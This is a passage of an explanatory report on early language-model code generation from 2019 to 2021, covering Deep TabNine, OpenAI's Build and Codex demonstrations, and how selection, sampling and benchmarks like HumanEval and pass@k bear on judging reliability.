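# Early demonstrations of code generation by large language models (2019–2021) and how far they anticipated later coding assistants

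## How language models write code, and what "reliable" can mean

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and by predicting repeatedly it can write prose or software. Between 2019 and 2021, a handful of tools and staged demonstrations showed language models writing code that fitted the code already on the screen. The best-known examples are Deep TabNine, an autocompleter for programmers; a demonstration by the AI company OpenAI at Microsoft's Build conference; the web-page generators that people built on OpenAI's model GPT-3; and Codex, the OpenAI model that first powered the assistant GitHub Copilot. Their successors are coding agents, which take a whole task, read and edit a project's files, run programs and correct their own mistakes over many steps.

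The early systems already did some of what the agents of 2026 do, but it is harder to say how much they showed about reliability. Reliability here means how often, and how predictably, a system writes correct code for the tasks people give it, including tasks that nobody chose for a demonstration. Judging reliability requires knowing something about how the models work and deciding what counts as correct.

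### Completion before language models

Programmers had automatic completion long before 2019. In an editor such as Visual Studio, typing a dot after an object's name brings up a list of its methods (the operations it supports). *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (2021) describes developers relying on such lists to learn unfamiliar code and save keystrokes. The simplest editors sorted the list alphabetically. Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues pointed out in *Pythia* (2019) that scrolling through such a list in a large library is often slower than typing the name. Statistical models put the likelier names first. PyReco, described in *Collective Intelligence for Smarter API Recommendations in Python* (2016), ranked method calls by relevance learned from open-source code. Other schemes counted how often each method occurs, or looked at the last few calls. For example, after a Python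 program checks that a file exists and then removes it, the next file operation is a rename or a move 22% of the time. Pythia, which Microsoft built into its IntelliCode extension, used a small neural network, and 92% of the time its top five suggestions included the method the programmer had used. All of these tools chose one name from a list, and the programmer still wrote the rest of the line.

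### Predicting the next token

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate code, the surrounding software gives the model the text so far, picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The model has no list of valid methods to consult. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, stopped this loop as soon as the model started a new function, class, comment, if-statement or print statement at the left margin, because it would otherwise have kept writing more functions.

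Nothing in this loop runs the code or checks it. The probabilities come from training, in which the model processes a huge body of text and an algorithm adjusts it so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To predict source code well, the model has to learn a good deal about how the parts of a program relate to each other. Packt Hub gave an example from Deep TabNine, which was trained on nearly two million files from the code-hosting site GitHub. The tool treated the result of `app.get_user()` as a single object with methods for setting its properties and the result of `app.get_users()` as a list, with only the English plural to distinguish them.

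### Context, and code that fits it

The context is all the text the model receives before it writes, such as the code above the cursor, a comment describing what the programmer wants, and perhaps other files from the project. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can consider at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory, distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training, and counts the model's own output as part of it.

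Context windows have become much larger. Pythia could use at most the previous 1,000 tokens, while Code Llama, one of the models in *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), could handle 100,000. Anthropic's documentation for a model released in September 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives a figure of one million. That is about 2,500 pages, based on the estimate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect it calls context rot, so what goes into the window matters as well as its size.

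Context-aware code generation means writing new code that correctly uses the names, functions and conventions in the code nearby. Suppose a programmer's file contains a small helper function, and the programmer has just typed the first two lines of another:

```python
def price_with_tax(price):
    return round(price * 1.2, 2)

def order_total(prices):
    """Add up the prices, each with tax."""
```

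The plain-language description in triple quotation marks is a docstring. A continuation that fits is one line long:

```python
    return sum(price_with_tax(p) for p in prices)
```

The model does not need to have seen `price_with_tax` in training, because the context shows the function's name, its single input and that it rounds to the cent. An older editor could have suggested the name once the programmer had typed a few letters of it. Here the model must produce the call before any of the name is typed, and apply it to each price in turn.

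### Fine-tuning on code

The text used to train a general language model includes some code. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a narrower kind of data. For Codex, OpenAI collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories in May 2020, then filtered out files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, which left 159 gigabytes. The model was still trained to predict the next token, but OpenAI changed the vocabulary. Python uses indentation to mark structure, and the GPT-3 vocabulary needed many tokens to represent blank space, so OpenAI added tokens for runs of spaces. This reduced the number of tokens needed to represent the same code by about 30%.

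"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the paper that introduced Codex, reported a surprising result. Starting from a model already trained on English text gave no better final performance than training from scratch, possibly because the code dataset was so large. It only made training converge faster. Code Llama's developers reported that, for a given budget, fine-tuning a general model beat training the same design on code alone. The two findings are compatible because faster convergence helps most when training is short.

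### Why the same request gives different code

The model outputs probabilities, and the software has to turn them into a choice. It could always take the likeliest token. Usually it draws one at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities, and this is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, the probability of drawing it at temperature *T* is

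exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the more likely token's probability rises to 94% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 67% at temperature 2. Chen and colleagues also used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, can help when the model has many tries, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. With one of their mid-sized models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best when the model had a single try, and 0.8 was best when it had a hundred tries and only one needed to work.

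A single answer is weak evidence of how reliably a model can do a task, because a correct answer looks the same whether the model had a high or low chance of producing it. The Codex paper gives the chance that one sample from its largest model passes the tests for each of three short problems: 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of letters in groups of three. If each request is an independent draw, a person who asks five times for the second function has about a 61% chance of getting at least one correct version and about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting five.

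Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation in practice, though in theory it should. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that sending one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can alter the last digits, and on a shared server that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical, though in a separate speed test the fixed version took 42 seconds instead of 26. Some vendors don't let users set the temperature to zero. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only permitted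 value for that model.

*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) was the first systematic study of how ChatGPT's code varies between identical requests. Such variation matters more for agents, because an early difference can change the rest of the run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on 500 real issues from open-source projects and found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent, using a model called DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. A stronger agent, using Devstral-2, scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same three measures, which made it more consistent, though its results still varied considerably between attempts.

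Evidence on whether newer models give consistent results is mixed. *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated a test of web development three times and found that the overall grade of Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of only 0.004 between runs, against about 0.025 for two older Claude models. However, that grade is an average over 32 applications, so it can stay steady even if the results for individual applications vary. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and open-weight model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Identical runs of one pairing differed more than the averages of the six pairings did, and they concluded that a single run is a random draw from a range of possible results.

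This kind of consistency is only part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes three more dimensions from safety-critical engineering: robustness (how well a system copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad its failures are). It also warns that a more capable system is not automatically more reliable.

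### Five levels of success

All these percentages depend on what counts as a success, and people have used the word to mean quite different things. It helps to separate five levels of success, each harder to reach than the last. Each of the first four is illustrated below with a line of code for the unfinished `order_total` function that reaches that level but may go no further.

1. The code looks plausible. `return sum(add_tax(p) for p in prices)` reads well, but the file has no function named `add_tax`, so the program crashes when it reaches the line.
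2. The code runs. `return price_with_tax(sum(prices))` runs, and taxes the total instead of each price. For three items at 0.99 it gives 3.56, where the docstring calls for 3.57.
3. The code passes its tests. `return sum(round(p * 1.2, 2) for p in prices)` gets every total right. It also writes the tax rate into the file a second time, and on the day somebody changes the rate in the helper, the orders will be wrong.
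4. The code fits the project and is safe. `return sum(price_with_tax(p) for p in prices)` reuses the helper and opens no security hole.
5. A maintainer, the person responsible for the project, would accept it. Even the line that fits may fail here, for instance if the maintainer is about to replace this part of the program.

Evidence that code meets one level of reliability does not show that it meets the next. An audience watching a demonstration can judge whether code looks plausible and, if the presenter runs it, whether it runs. Plausible appearance is a poor guide to correctness. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs by how closely their text resembled a reference solution, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. They also found that Codex called functions that did not exist, which is the error in the `add_tax` line.

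Tests are much better evidence, but only for the behavior they check. A test that runs `order_total` on prices of 10 and 20 would accept the version that taxes the total, since both methods give 36. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests from real projects sometimes fail a sound solution that takes a different approach, because they were written to check one particular change.

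*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes produced by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three of the projects involved reviewed 296 contributions. METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on the agents, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. But it does mean that test scores can overstate how much of the work is usable without revision.

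Benchmark designers have since begun to test the higher levels. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) treat correctness as the minimum and ask whether the maintainer would merge the change. The grading combines hidden tests with a checklist that maintainers wrote, covering such things as whether the change breaks existing features and follows the project's conventions (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Nobody graded the systems of 2019 to 2021 this way when they appeared.

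### Chronology

- July 2019: Jacob Jackson, a student at the University of Waterloo, launches Deep TabNine, as Wan reported in *Deep TabNine* (2019).
- May 2020: OpenAI demonstrates a code-writing model at Microsoft's Build conference.
- July 2020: People with early access to GPT-3 share demonstrations of it generating web pages.
- June 2021: GitHub opens a technical preview of Copilot.
- July 2021: OpenAI publishes the Codex paper.
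- 2025 on: Coding agents reach the market, among them a new OpenAI product that reuses the name Codex.

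## Public demonstrations, 2019–2021

Four demonstrations drew most of the public attention in these years: the launch of Deep TabNine in July 2019, OpenAI's appearance at Build in May 2020, the web-page generators that Sharif Shameem built on GPT-3 in July 2020, and OpenAI's live Codex session in August 2021. They differed in what the person typed, what the model added, and whether viewers could try the system themselves. The last difference greatly affected how much anyone could learn from watching.

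### Deep TabNine

Jackson began work on TabNine in February 2018 and launched it that November, according to Vincent's (2019) article for The Verge, reposted under the headline *With Autocompletion Software, Google Introduces AI-Assisted Coding*. Google had no part in the tool. The first version learned only from the user's current project. Deep TabNine added a model already trained on other people's code. Jackson based it on GPT-2, an OpenAI model for ordinary prose and the predecessor of GPT-3. Wan reported that news of the launch drew more than 4,000 likes on Twitter within a day.

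The tool took what the programmer had typed so far and displayed a short menu of continuations, each with a probability beside it. The programmer picked one or kept typing. The `get_user` and `get_users` example described earlier came from the launch post. Tabnine describes it as type inference in dynamically typed languages, such as Python, where the programmer need not declare what kind of value a function returns. A conventional tool would have to find the function's definition and work out the type from it. Guessing from the plural name is a good guess for most programs, but it would mislead if `get_users` returned the number of users.

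Packt also reported that the model could negate words across an if/else statement, so that the message in the second branch was the opposite of the message in the first. It reported too that the model used plain English documentation to infer a function's name, its inputs and what it returns. Both abilities depend on English, so a model designed for prose was a sensible starting point.

Users soon posted examples of their own. Franck Nijhof, an IT manager who worked on home-automation software, posted one from a new script he was writing. He pointed out that the variable in it, `GIT_CONFIG`, was new and that the script had so far only declared it. A Ruby programmer who kept a collection of examples typed `{"B1" => "X", "B2" => "Y", "` and got the suggestion `B3" => "Z"}`, which continues both sequences. The programmer judged the tool "more of a delightful agent of surprise than a reliable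 logical assistant".

Jackson was also modest about Deep TabNine. According to Vincent, Jackson agreed with the complaint that it did best on rote code, the kind that programmers have written thousands of times with small variations, and worse on new problems. Jackson compared the change to moving from a phone keyboard to a full-sized one. Asked about telling a computer what to write and having it do so, Jackson said, "We're nowhere close to that at the moment". Seven years later, coding agents take whole tasks described in plain language.

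The model needed too much computing power to respond quickly on a laptop, so Jackson ran it on servers and offered access as a beta service. Programmers had to send their code to somebody else's machine, though Packt reported plans for a smaller local model and for companies to run the full one themselves. The beta also let programmers test the tool on their own work. The blog post *Fun with GPT-3* (2020) describes about a year of using TabNine, by the end of which its author could not imagine life without it. The post credits the tool with completing whole lines and with picking up local repetition to suggest the next step. Testimonials like this come from people who liked the tool enough to keep it, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. They are still better evidence than a prepared clip, because the tasks came from ordinary work and were not picked to make the tool look good.

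### Build 2020

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented OpenAI's demonstration during a talk by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, about a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. *Transformer Revolution* (Bukatin, 2020) dates the demonstration to 20 May and links to a recording, where the introduction to it starts at 29:10. WIRED described the system the following year as a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on code from GitHub.

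The presenter typed a function's name and a comment describing its purpose, and the model wrote the body in Python. One of the functions checked whether a string is a palindrome, a text that reads the same in both directions. A request of this kind takes two lines:

```python
def is_palindrome(s):
    """Check whether a string is a palindrome"""
```

The usual way to check for a palindrome takes one line, `return s == s[::-1]`, which compares the string with its reversal. This makes the task a fair test of whether the model can connect an English description to code, but an easy one, since the same solution appears in many programs and tutorials.

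Later functions were harder to explain as recall. When the presenter asked for a function to print a receipt, the model wrote one that called a helper method from earlier in the same file to retrieve the items in the order. The helper was specific to that file, so the model was using context, as in the `order_total` example. One viewer that week described the feature as keeping context across functions, and another was impressed that the model could use "verbs" that the programmer had defined.

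By one viewer's account, the model also made an error during the demonstration in a function called `compute_total_price`, and the presenter reworded the comment to correct it. The second version took 80% off a price where the programmer wanted 20% off. Multiplying by 0.2 instead of 0.8 can cause this bug, and the resulting code runs without an error message and looks reasonable on a quick reading. The presenter treated the bug as minor and easy to find and fix, which it was in a few lines of code that someone was explaining.

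A VentureBeat columnist (2020) called the code-writing "incredible" but "not terribly practical". Microsoft had released IntelliCode for general use a year earlier, and the columnist was more interested in how that tool would develop, arguing that helping developers to code was more useful for the time being than trying to code for them. In *OpenAI code generation breakthrough*, the blogger dmm (2020) described the code-writing as a considerable step towards an artificial junior software engineer, though it was not yet ready to be used as one.

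### Web pages from GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 eight days after the Build demonstration. On 11 June it opened a private beta, which gave selected people access to the model through a programming interface. By mid-July these users were sharing clips almost daily. Shameem, co-founder of the company Debuild, posted two of the most widely shared.

The first was a layout generator. Shameem typed a description of a page, and GPT-3 wrote the code for it in JSX, a notation used with React, a popular JavaScript library for building web interfaces. One description began "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons", according to Business Insider. The tool then displayed the code as a page, so viewers could compare the result with the description without reading code.

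With the second clip, on 17 July, Shameem wrote that GPT-3 had produced a "functioning" React app from a description. This went further than producing a layout, because an app has to respond when somebody uses it. Prototypr's *GPT-3 Design Hype* collected both clips and described Debuild as a faster way to develop web apps. Shameem hoped that people without technical training would use the tool to design sites, and expected it to increase the number of programmers.

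Deep TabNine and the Build model were both trained on a large collection of code. The people posting these clips did no training. They steered GPT-3 through the text they gave it, often a few examples of the output they wanted followed by a new request. The maker of a plug-in for the design program Figma, which appeared the day after Shameem's app, explained how it worked. The plug-in used a simple way of describing a Figma canvas in text. GPT-3 received a few examples of these descriptions and wrote a new one to match the user's request. Ordinary software then converted that description into Figma instructions, arranged the frame, fetched photographs from an image library and added icons from an icon set. Much of what made the result look finished came from that software. Some requests needed no examples, and one user reported getting CSS, the language that controls a web page's appearance,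 from the request alone.

It is hard to tell from the clips how much of this code was new. Google's home page is one of the most familiar pages on the web, so a model trained on web text would be well prepared for a request for a logo, a search box and two gray buttons. A finished page is also evidence only for the lower levels of success, because it shows that the code runs and the page looks right, but not whether another programmer could maintain the code.

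Max Woolf, a data scientist, published a rare estimate of how often GPT-3 succeeded, though at writing jokes rather than code. Willison (2020) quoted it on 18 July, during the excitement about GPT-3. Woolf had been generating tweets, and judged 30–40% of GPT-3's to be usable as comedy, compared with 5–10% of GPT-2's. Woolf called this a massive improvement, but wrote that it still implied a failure rate of 60–70%, which was "patently unsuitable for a production application". People following a curated account would not have seen those failures.

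### The live Codex session

In August 2021 Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI presented Codex in a thirty-minute live broadcast. They showed an improved version of the model behind Copilot, which was already in preview. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported four demonstrations. The first was the traditional first exercise in programming. A presenter told Codex to "say Hello World" and got back a Python program that prints "Hello, World!". Video Highlight's *OpenAI Codex Live Demo*, a summary of the recording, adds that the presenters used a single model for more than a dozen programming languages.

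The Codex demonstration required less of the user than the one at Build. At Build, the presenter named each function, listed its inputs and wrote a comment in the right place, which requires knowing how to divide a program into functions. The "Hello World" request was just an instruction in English. Brockman described Codex as a way to remove barriers for people who want to start programming.

Commenters on Slashdot, a technology news site, replied that programmers had long ago agreed that plain language was too ambiguous for programming. One argued that users are bad at describing what they need, and that developers find out by asking them questions. The point was fair, because Codex as shown that day took an instruction and produced code without asking any questions. But it is an objection to one-way exchanges more than to English, since programmers also receive instructions in English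 and then ask about the gaps.

A live broadcast limits editing, but the presenters still choose the tasks and can rehearse them. Dynamically Typed praised Codex but left open how well it would work with arbitrary programming interfaces and outside a controlled demonstration. OpenAI let outsiders test this by offering the same improved version in a private beta and a coding challenge.

### What viewers argued about

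The Build demonstration provoked the sharpest disagreement, partly because nobody outside the companies could run the model. In one online discussion among programmers, a participant bet that it was "mostly faked". When others pressed, the participant claimed only that the presenters had used exact phrases they knew would work. This skeptic was building a competing product, and cheerfully agreed when someone recalled thinking that product's demonstration must have been faked. A commenter on dmm's blog claimed from the start only that OpenAI had found several examples that worked and shown those.

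dmm answered that Altman had nothing to gain from presenting a dead end and a reputation to lose, and admitted that this was a judgment about Altman and not just about the demonstration. In the programmers' discussion, someone who had built software that turned English into database queries thought the examples entirely feasible, and pointed out that OpenAI had never said the system was general. Better evidence was in the recording itself. A company that was faking its results would have little reason to include a wrong discount. Once outsiders had used GPT-3 and then Codex for themselves, the accusation of outright fakery had nothing left to stand on. The narrower charge is more serious, because careful selection is compatible with complete honesty about each example.

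Critics also complained that the output was no better than a search result. Any programmer can find a palindrome checker on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers post questions and answers. In 2019, a Slashdot user commenting on *New AI-Assisted Coding Tool Called 'Amazing'* had already wondered whether Deep TabNine was simply a database of such answers. The skeptic at Build said that reversing a list was nothing, and that "something real" would be a function that fetched a company's customers from its payment service, filtered them and checked them against its sales records.

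The complaint that the output amounts to a search result is hard to answer for the palindrome, but weaker for the receipt function. A search could have returned code for printing a receipt, and the programmer would then have had to adapt it to the classes and methods in the file, which the model did itself. The skeptic, who had worked with receipt printers for years, replied that putting text on a screen is trivial and that the hard part is the thousands of lines of code that control the device and cut the paper. That is a good argument that the demonstration covered only a small part of a real job, but not that the output was a search result.

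*All GPT skills are translation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took a middle position. It argued that language models are good at mapping one familiar kind of text to another, and that turning English comments into Python was an example of this and less miraculous than it looked. The post also suggested that training on Python alone would probably work much less well than fine-tuning a model that already knew English. The Codex paper's comparison, described earlier, did not support this prediction for final performance. Even so, the palindrome and receipt examples fit the post's description of the task as translation.

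Some viewers expected small changes of wording to break the system. The skeptic predicted that removing a single word from a comment would make it fail, because the missing information was in the programmer's head. Another viewer imagined spending hours adjusting a comment until the right code came out, and asked how that was better than adjusting the code. Someone replied that people also have to interpret incomplete requests. A person asked to schedule delivery drivers according to the weather looks at the tools available and works out a procedure, and there was no reason in principle, on this view, why a model could not do the same. Neither side could test its view in May 2020. In the one relevant case in the recording, rewording the comment changed the code but did not make it right, and sampling alone could have caused the change.

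The objection that has held up best was about the effort of checking generated code. One viewer of the Build demonstration wrote that deciding whether such code is correct is essentially debugging somebody else's code without them around. This may be simple for a short function, but the difficulty grows faster than the length. Another viewer called the demonstration "instant legacy code generation"; legacy code is old code that nobody present fully understands. A Slashdot commenter had earlier said of Deep TabNine that analyzing code is significantly harder than writing it, so a competent programmer who used the tool would become less productive.

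Defenders of Deep TabNine argued, with good reason for short suggestions, that a programmer who already has a line in mind only needs to see whether the suggestion matches it, so a tool can be wrong half the time and still save typing. Others found that stopping to read suggestions interrupted their thinking and canceled the gain. The defenders' argument is weaker for longer suggestions, because someone who asks for a whole function often has no finished version in mind and has to read the result as they would read another person's code. The wrong discount at Build is the kind of error that is easy to miss in a quick read. Agents now run the code and its tests before handing it over, which reduces the checking a person has to do, but someone still has to judge whatever the tests don't cover.

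The most enthusiastic viewers said the model had made real design decisions about how to compute values, which nearby methods to reuse and what the printed output should look like. One disputed the usual dismissal of the model's code as boilerplate (routine filler), arguing that if anything in the example was boilerplate, it was what the human had typed, and that the computer had done the programming. The skeptic saw the same decisions as a warning, since the model had made assumptions that nobody had approved, and considered the difficult parts of software to be abstraction, security, data integrity and fitting one system to another.

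Both descriptions are accurate. The model filled gaps that the programmer had left open, which is what makes such a tool useful, and it did so without requesting clarification. Whether that is a benefit depends on how often it fills such gaps well, and three or four functions were too few to tell.

### How selection changes the odds

A polished presentation can differ greatly from a model's typical performance. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that do not come from any of these systems, that a model writes a correct function 30% of the time, that each attempt is independent, and that a presenter wants to show four functions. With one attempt at each, the chance that all four are correct is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, so almost every such presentation would contain a failure.

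If the presenter makes ten attempts at each function beforehand and shows the best, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, so the chance of at least one correct version is 97.2%. Forty trial runs therefore raise the chance of showing all four functions working from about 0.8% (0.3⁴) to about 89% (0.972⁴), with no change to the model. In general, with success rate *p* and *k* attempts per function, the chance of showing all *n* functions working is (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)ⁿ.

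| Success rate per attempt | Four correct, one attempt each | Four correct, best of ten each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 18% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 89% |
| 60% | 13% | 99.96% |
| 90% | 66% | almost 100% |

Comparing the rows shows how much a viewer can learn from a flawless demonstration. Suppose the viewer wants to know whether a model's success rate is 30% or 90%. If the presenter made one attempt at each function, a flawless demonstration is 81 times as likely from the better model, so it is strong evidence for the higher rate. If the presenter picked the best of ten attempts at each function, it is only about 1.1 times as likely, so the viewer learns almost nothing about which model is being shown.

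Presenters can also select the tasks. If a model always succeeded on half of all programming tasks and always failed on the other half, a presenter who knew which half was which could give a flawless live demonstration without retries, and repeating the same tasks would never reveal the failures. Real models' chances of success also vary by task, though less sharply. Codex's ranged from 0.9 to 0.005 on the three short problems described earlier. A live broadcast such as the Codex session therefore addresses the concern about retries but not the concern about task selection.

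None of this shows that OpenAI or Shameem made ten attempts, or any other particular number. Viewers did not know the number, so they could not work out a success rate from what they saw. The visible errors at Build make heavy selection somewhat less likely there, because a presenter choosing only the best results would probably have dropped the discount example.

Errors also accumulate when a program has many parts. One viewer of the Build demonstration, who believed it was genuine, remarked that even an 80% success rate on individual expressions would produce a lot of bugs over time. An expression is a small piece of code that computes a value, and a short function may contain ten. If each has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To get all ten right half the time, the model would need a success rate of about 93% on each.

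The calculation applies only if nobody corrects mistakes before the code is finished. With a tool like Deep TabNine, the programmer sees each suggestion and can reject the bad ones, so an 80% success rate would be pleasant to work with. A system that writes the whole function before anybody looks needs much higher accuracy, or some way of finding its own mistakes. The same viewer guessed that, for most programmers, the Build system would save about as much work as it created. The viewer saw a clearer benefit for programmers who are blind or have lost dexterity, for whom typing is a large part of the effort.

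One genuine success shows that a behavior is possible, so after Build it was reasonable to believe that a language model could read a helper function in a file and call it correctly in new code, however many failed attempts the audience did not see. Measuring how often this happens requires fixing the tasks in advance and counting every attempt. According to the account of the Codex session in Dynamically Typed, the demonstrations people were making with GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 inspired OpenAI's researchers to build a benchmark of such tasks, and then to train a model to do well on it.

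## Tests of correctness on short programs

OpenAI's researchers built HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems that they wrote by hand. Each problem consists of a function's name and inputs, a docstring, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. The model receives everything above the function's body and writes the body, and a program then runs the tests on it. OpenAI published the problems and the testing software with the Codex paper in July 2021, so other researchers could measure their own models the same way.

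### From comparing text to running code

Until then, most researchers had scored generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. They usually used BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short runs of words the output shares with the reference. BLEU is easy to use because nobody has to write tests or run the code. It suits programs badly, because the same behavior can be written in very different ways and a small change in the text can alter what a program does. A correct version of the earlier `order_total` function that loops through the prices and keeps a running total shares little text with the one-line reference. The faulty `price_with_tax(sum(prices))` consists almost entirely of pieces that also appear in the reference.

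Three papers from 2021 compared BLEU scores with correctness. Chen and colleagues found that some wrong programs scored higher than correct ones. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) tested models on problems at three levels of difficulty. GPT-Neo, an open model with a design similar to GPT-3's, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems and none of the competition problems, yet its BLEU score was 27.1 on the introductory problems and 29.3 on the competition problems. A much smaller and weaker model scored 30.2 on the competition problems. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), from Google Research, found little correlation between a problem's BLEU scores and the share of samples that solved it.

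Running the code on unit tests avoids this, and programmers usually judge each other's work the same way before accepting it. Researchers who turned pseudocode into C++ in 2019 had already used this method, counting a problem as solved if any of several samples passed its tests. Running generated programs is risky because they are often wrong and some public code is malicious. OpenAI therefore ran Codex's programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept them from altering the host computer or reaching the wider network.

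### The pass@k measure

A model's success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* generated solutions passes all the tests.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, as in the earlier calculation of a presenter's best of ten. Nobody knows *p*, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. Chen and colleagues generated *n* solutions to each problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counted the number *c* that passed. Now imagine drawing *k* of those *n* solutions at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* solutions from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those choices contain only failures. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of drawing nothing but failures, so

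pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

and the benchmark score is the average of this over all the problems.

Suppose a model writes five solutions and two of them pass. The five solutions form C(5, 2) = 10 pairs, and C(3, 2) = 3 of those pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70.

Using the observed rate of 2/5 as *p* in the first formula gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, but this shortcut gives results that are too low on average. It amounts to putting the first solution back before drawing the second, so the same failure can come up twice. Suppose the model's true rate is 40%, which makes the true pass@2 exactly 0.64. For a batch with two passing solutions, the shortcut matches this value, while the estimator from the Codex paper gives 0.70. But the number of passing solutions varies from one batch of five to the next, and over many batches the shortcut averages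 0.59, while the estimator averages 0.64. The estimator is unbiased because any *k* of the *n* solutions are *k* independent attempts, and the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For HumanEval, OpenAI used 200 samples per problem and values of *k* up to 100. Because C(200, 100) has 59 digits, the published software multiplies a series of fractions instead of computing it.

A high score at a large *k* is useful only if there is a way to pick out a solution that works. When a programmer supplies tests, the software can run a hundred solutions and return one that passes. A completion tool in an editor usually has no tests to run and can show only one or a few suggestions, so pass@1 is closer to what its users experience.

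### Codex on HumanEval

The table gives the main results from the Codex paper. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Parameters | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabnine, largest free model | not given | 2.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
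| Codex, small | 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, largest | 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

The paper's summary gives the last figure as 70.2%. GPT models that weren't fine-tuned on code scored about zero, including one with 12 billion parameters. The largest Codex model had the same size and design, so the fine-tuning accounts for the difference. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, whose training data was 8% GitHub code, scored in between.

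Tabnine's 2.6% is the closest available correctness score for the kind of tool Jackson launched in 2019. It covers only the free model as of 2021, and the test requires whole functions, which are hard for a tool designed to finish lines.

Codex's success rate averaged 28.8% but varied widely between problems. If it had been 28.8% on every problem, ten samples per problem would have solved 97% of them, and a hundred would have solved practically all. The measured figures were 46.8% and 72.3%. Codex must have been fairly reliable on some problems and almost always wrong on others, and a user with a new problem could not easily tell which kind it was.

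Chen and colleagues trained a further version, Codex-S, on correct standalone functions. About 10,000 of its training problems came from programming contests and interview-preparation sites, and about 40,000 from functions that ran during the automated tests of open-source projects. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample, and 77.5% when at least one of a hundred samples had to be correct. Chen and colleagues also chose one of the hundred without running tests, by taking the solution whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model, and this solved 44.5%. The model's probabilities were a weak guide to correctness, since on another 33% of the problems this method chose a wrong solution although at least one of the hundred passed the tests.

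The researchers also trained a version to describe existing code, and graded 1,640 of its docstrings by hand. A single attempt was correct 20.3% of the time. The model often left out an important detail, such as rounding to two decimal places, and sometimes imitated programmers' less helpful docstrings, such as "I just found this function online". Explaining code later became a standard feature of assistants, but in 2021 it was no easier for these models than writing code.

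The scores were modest by human standards. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student at the end of an introductory computer science course to solve more of the problems than Codex did, although Codex had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than a programmer encounters in a career.

### The larger GPT-3

The GPT models that OpenAI scored at zero in the Codex paper had at most 12 billion parameters, so the result is not a direct measure of the largest GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model behind the web-page generators of July 2020. Two other groups did test a model of that size.

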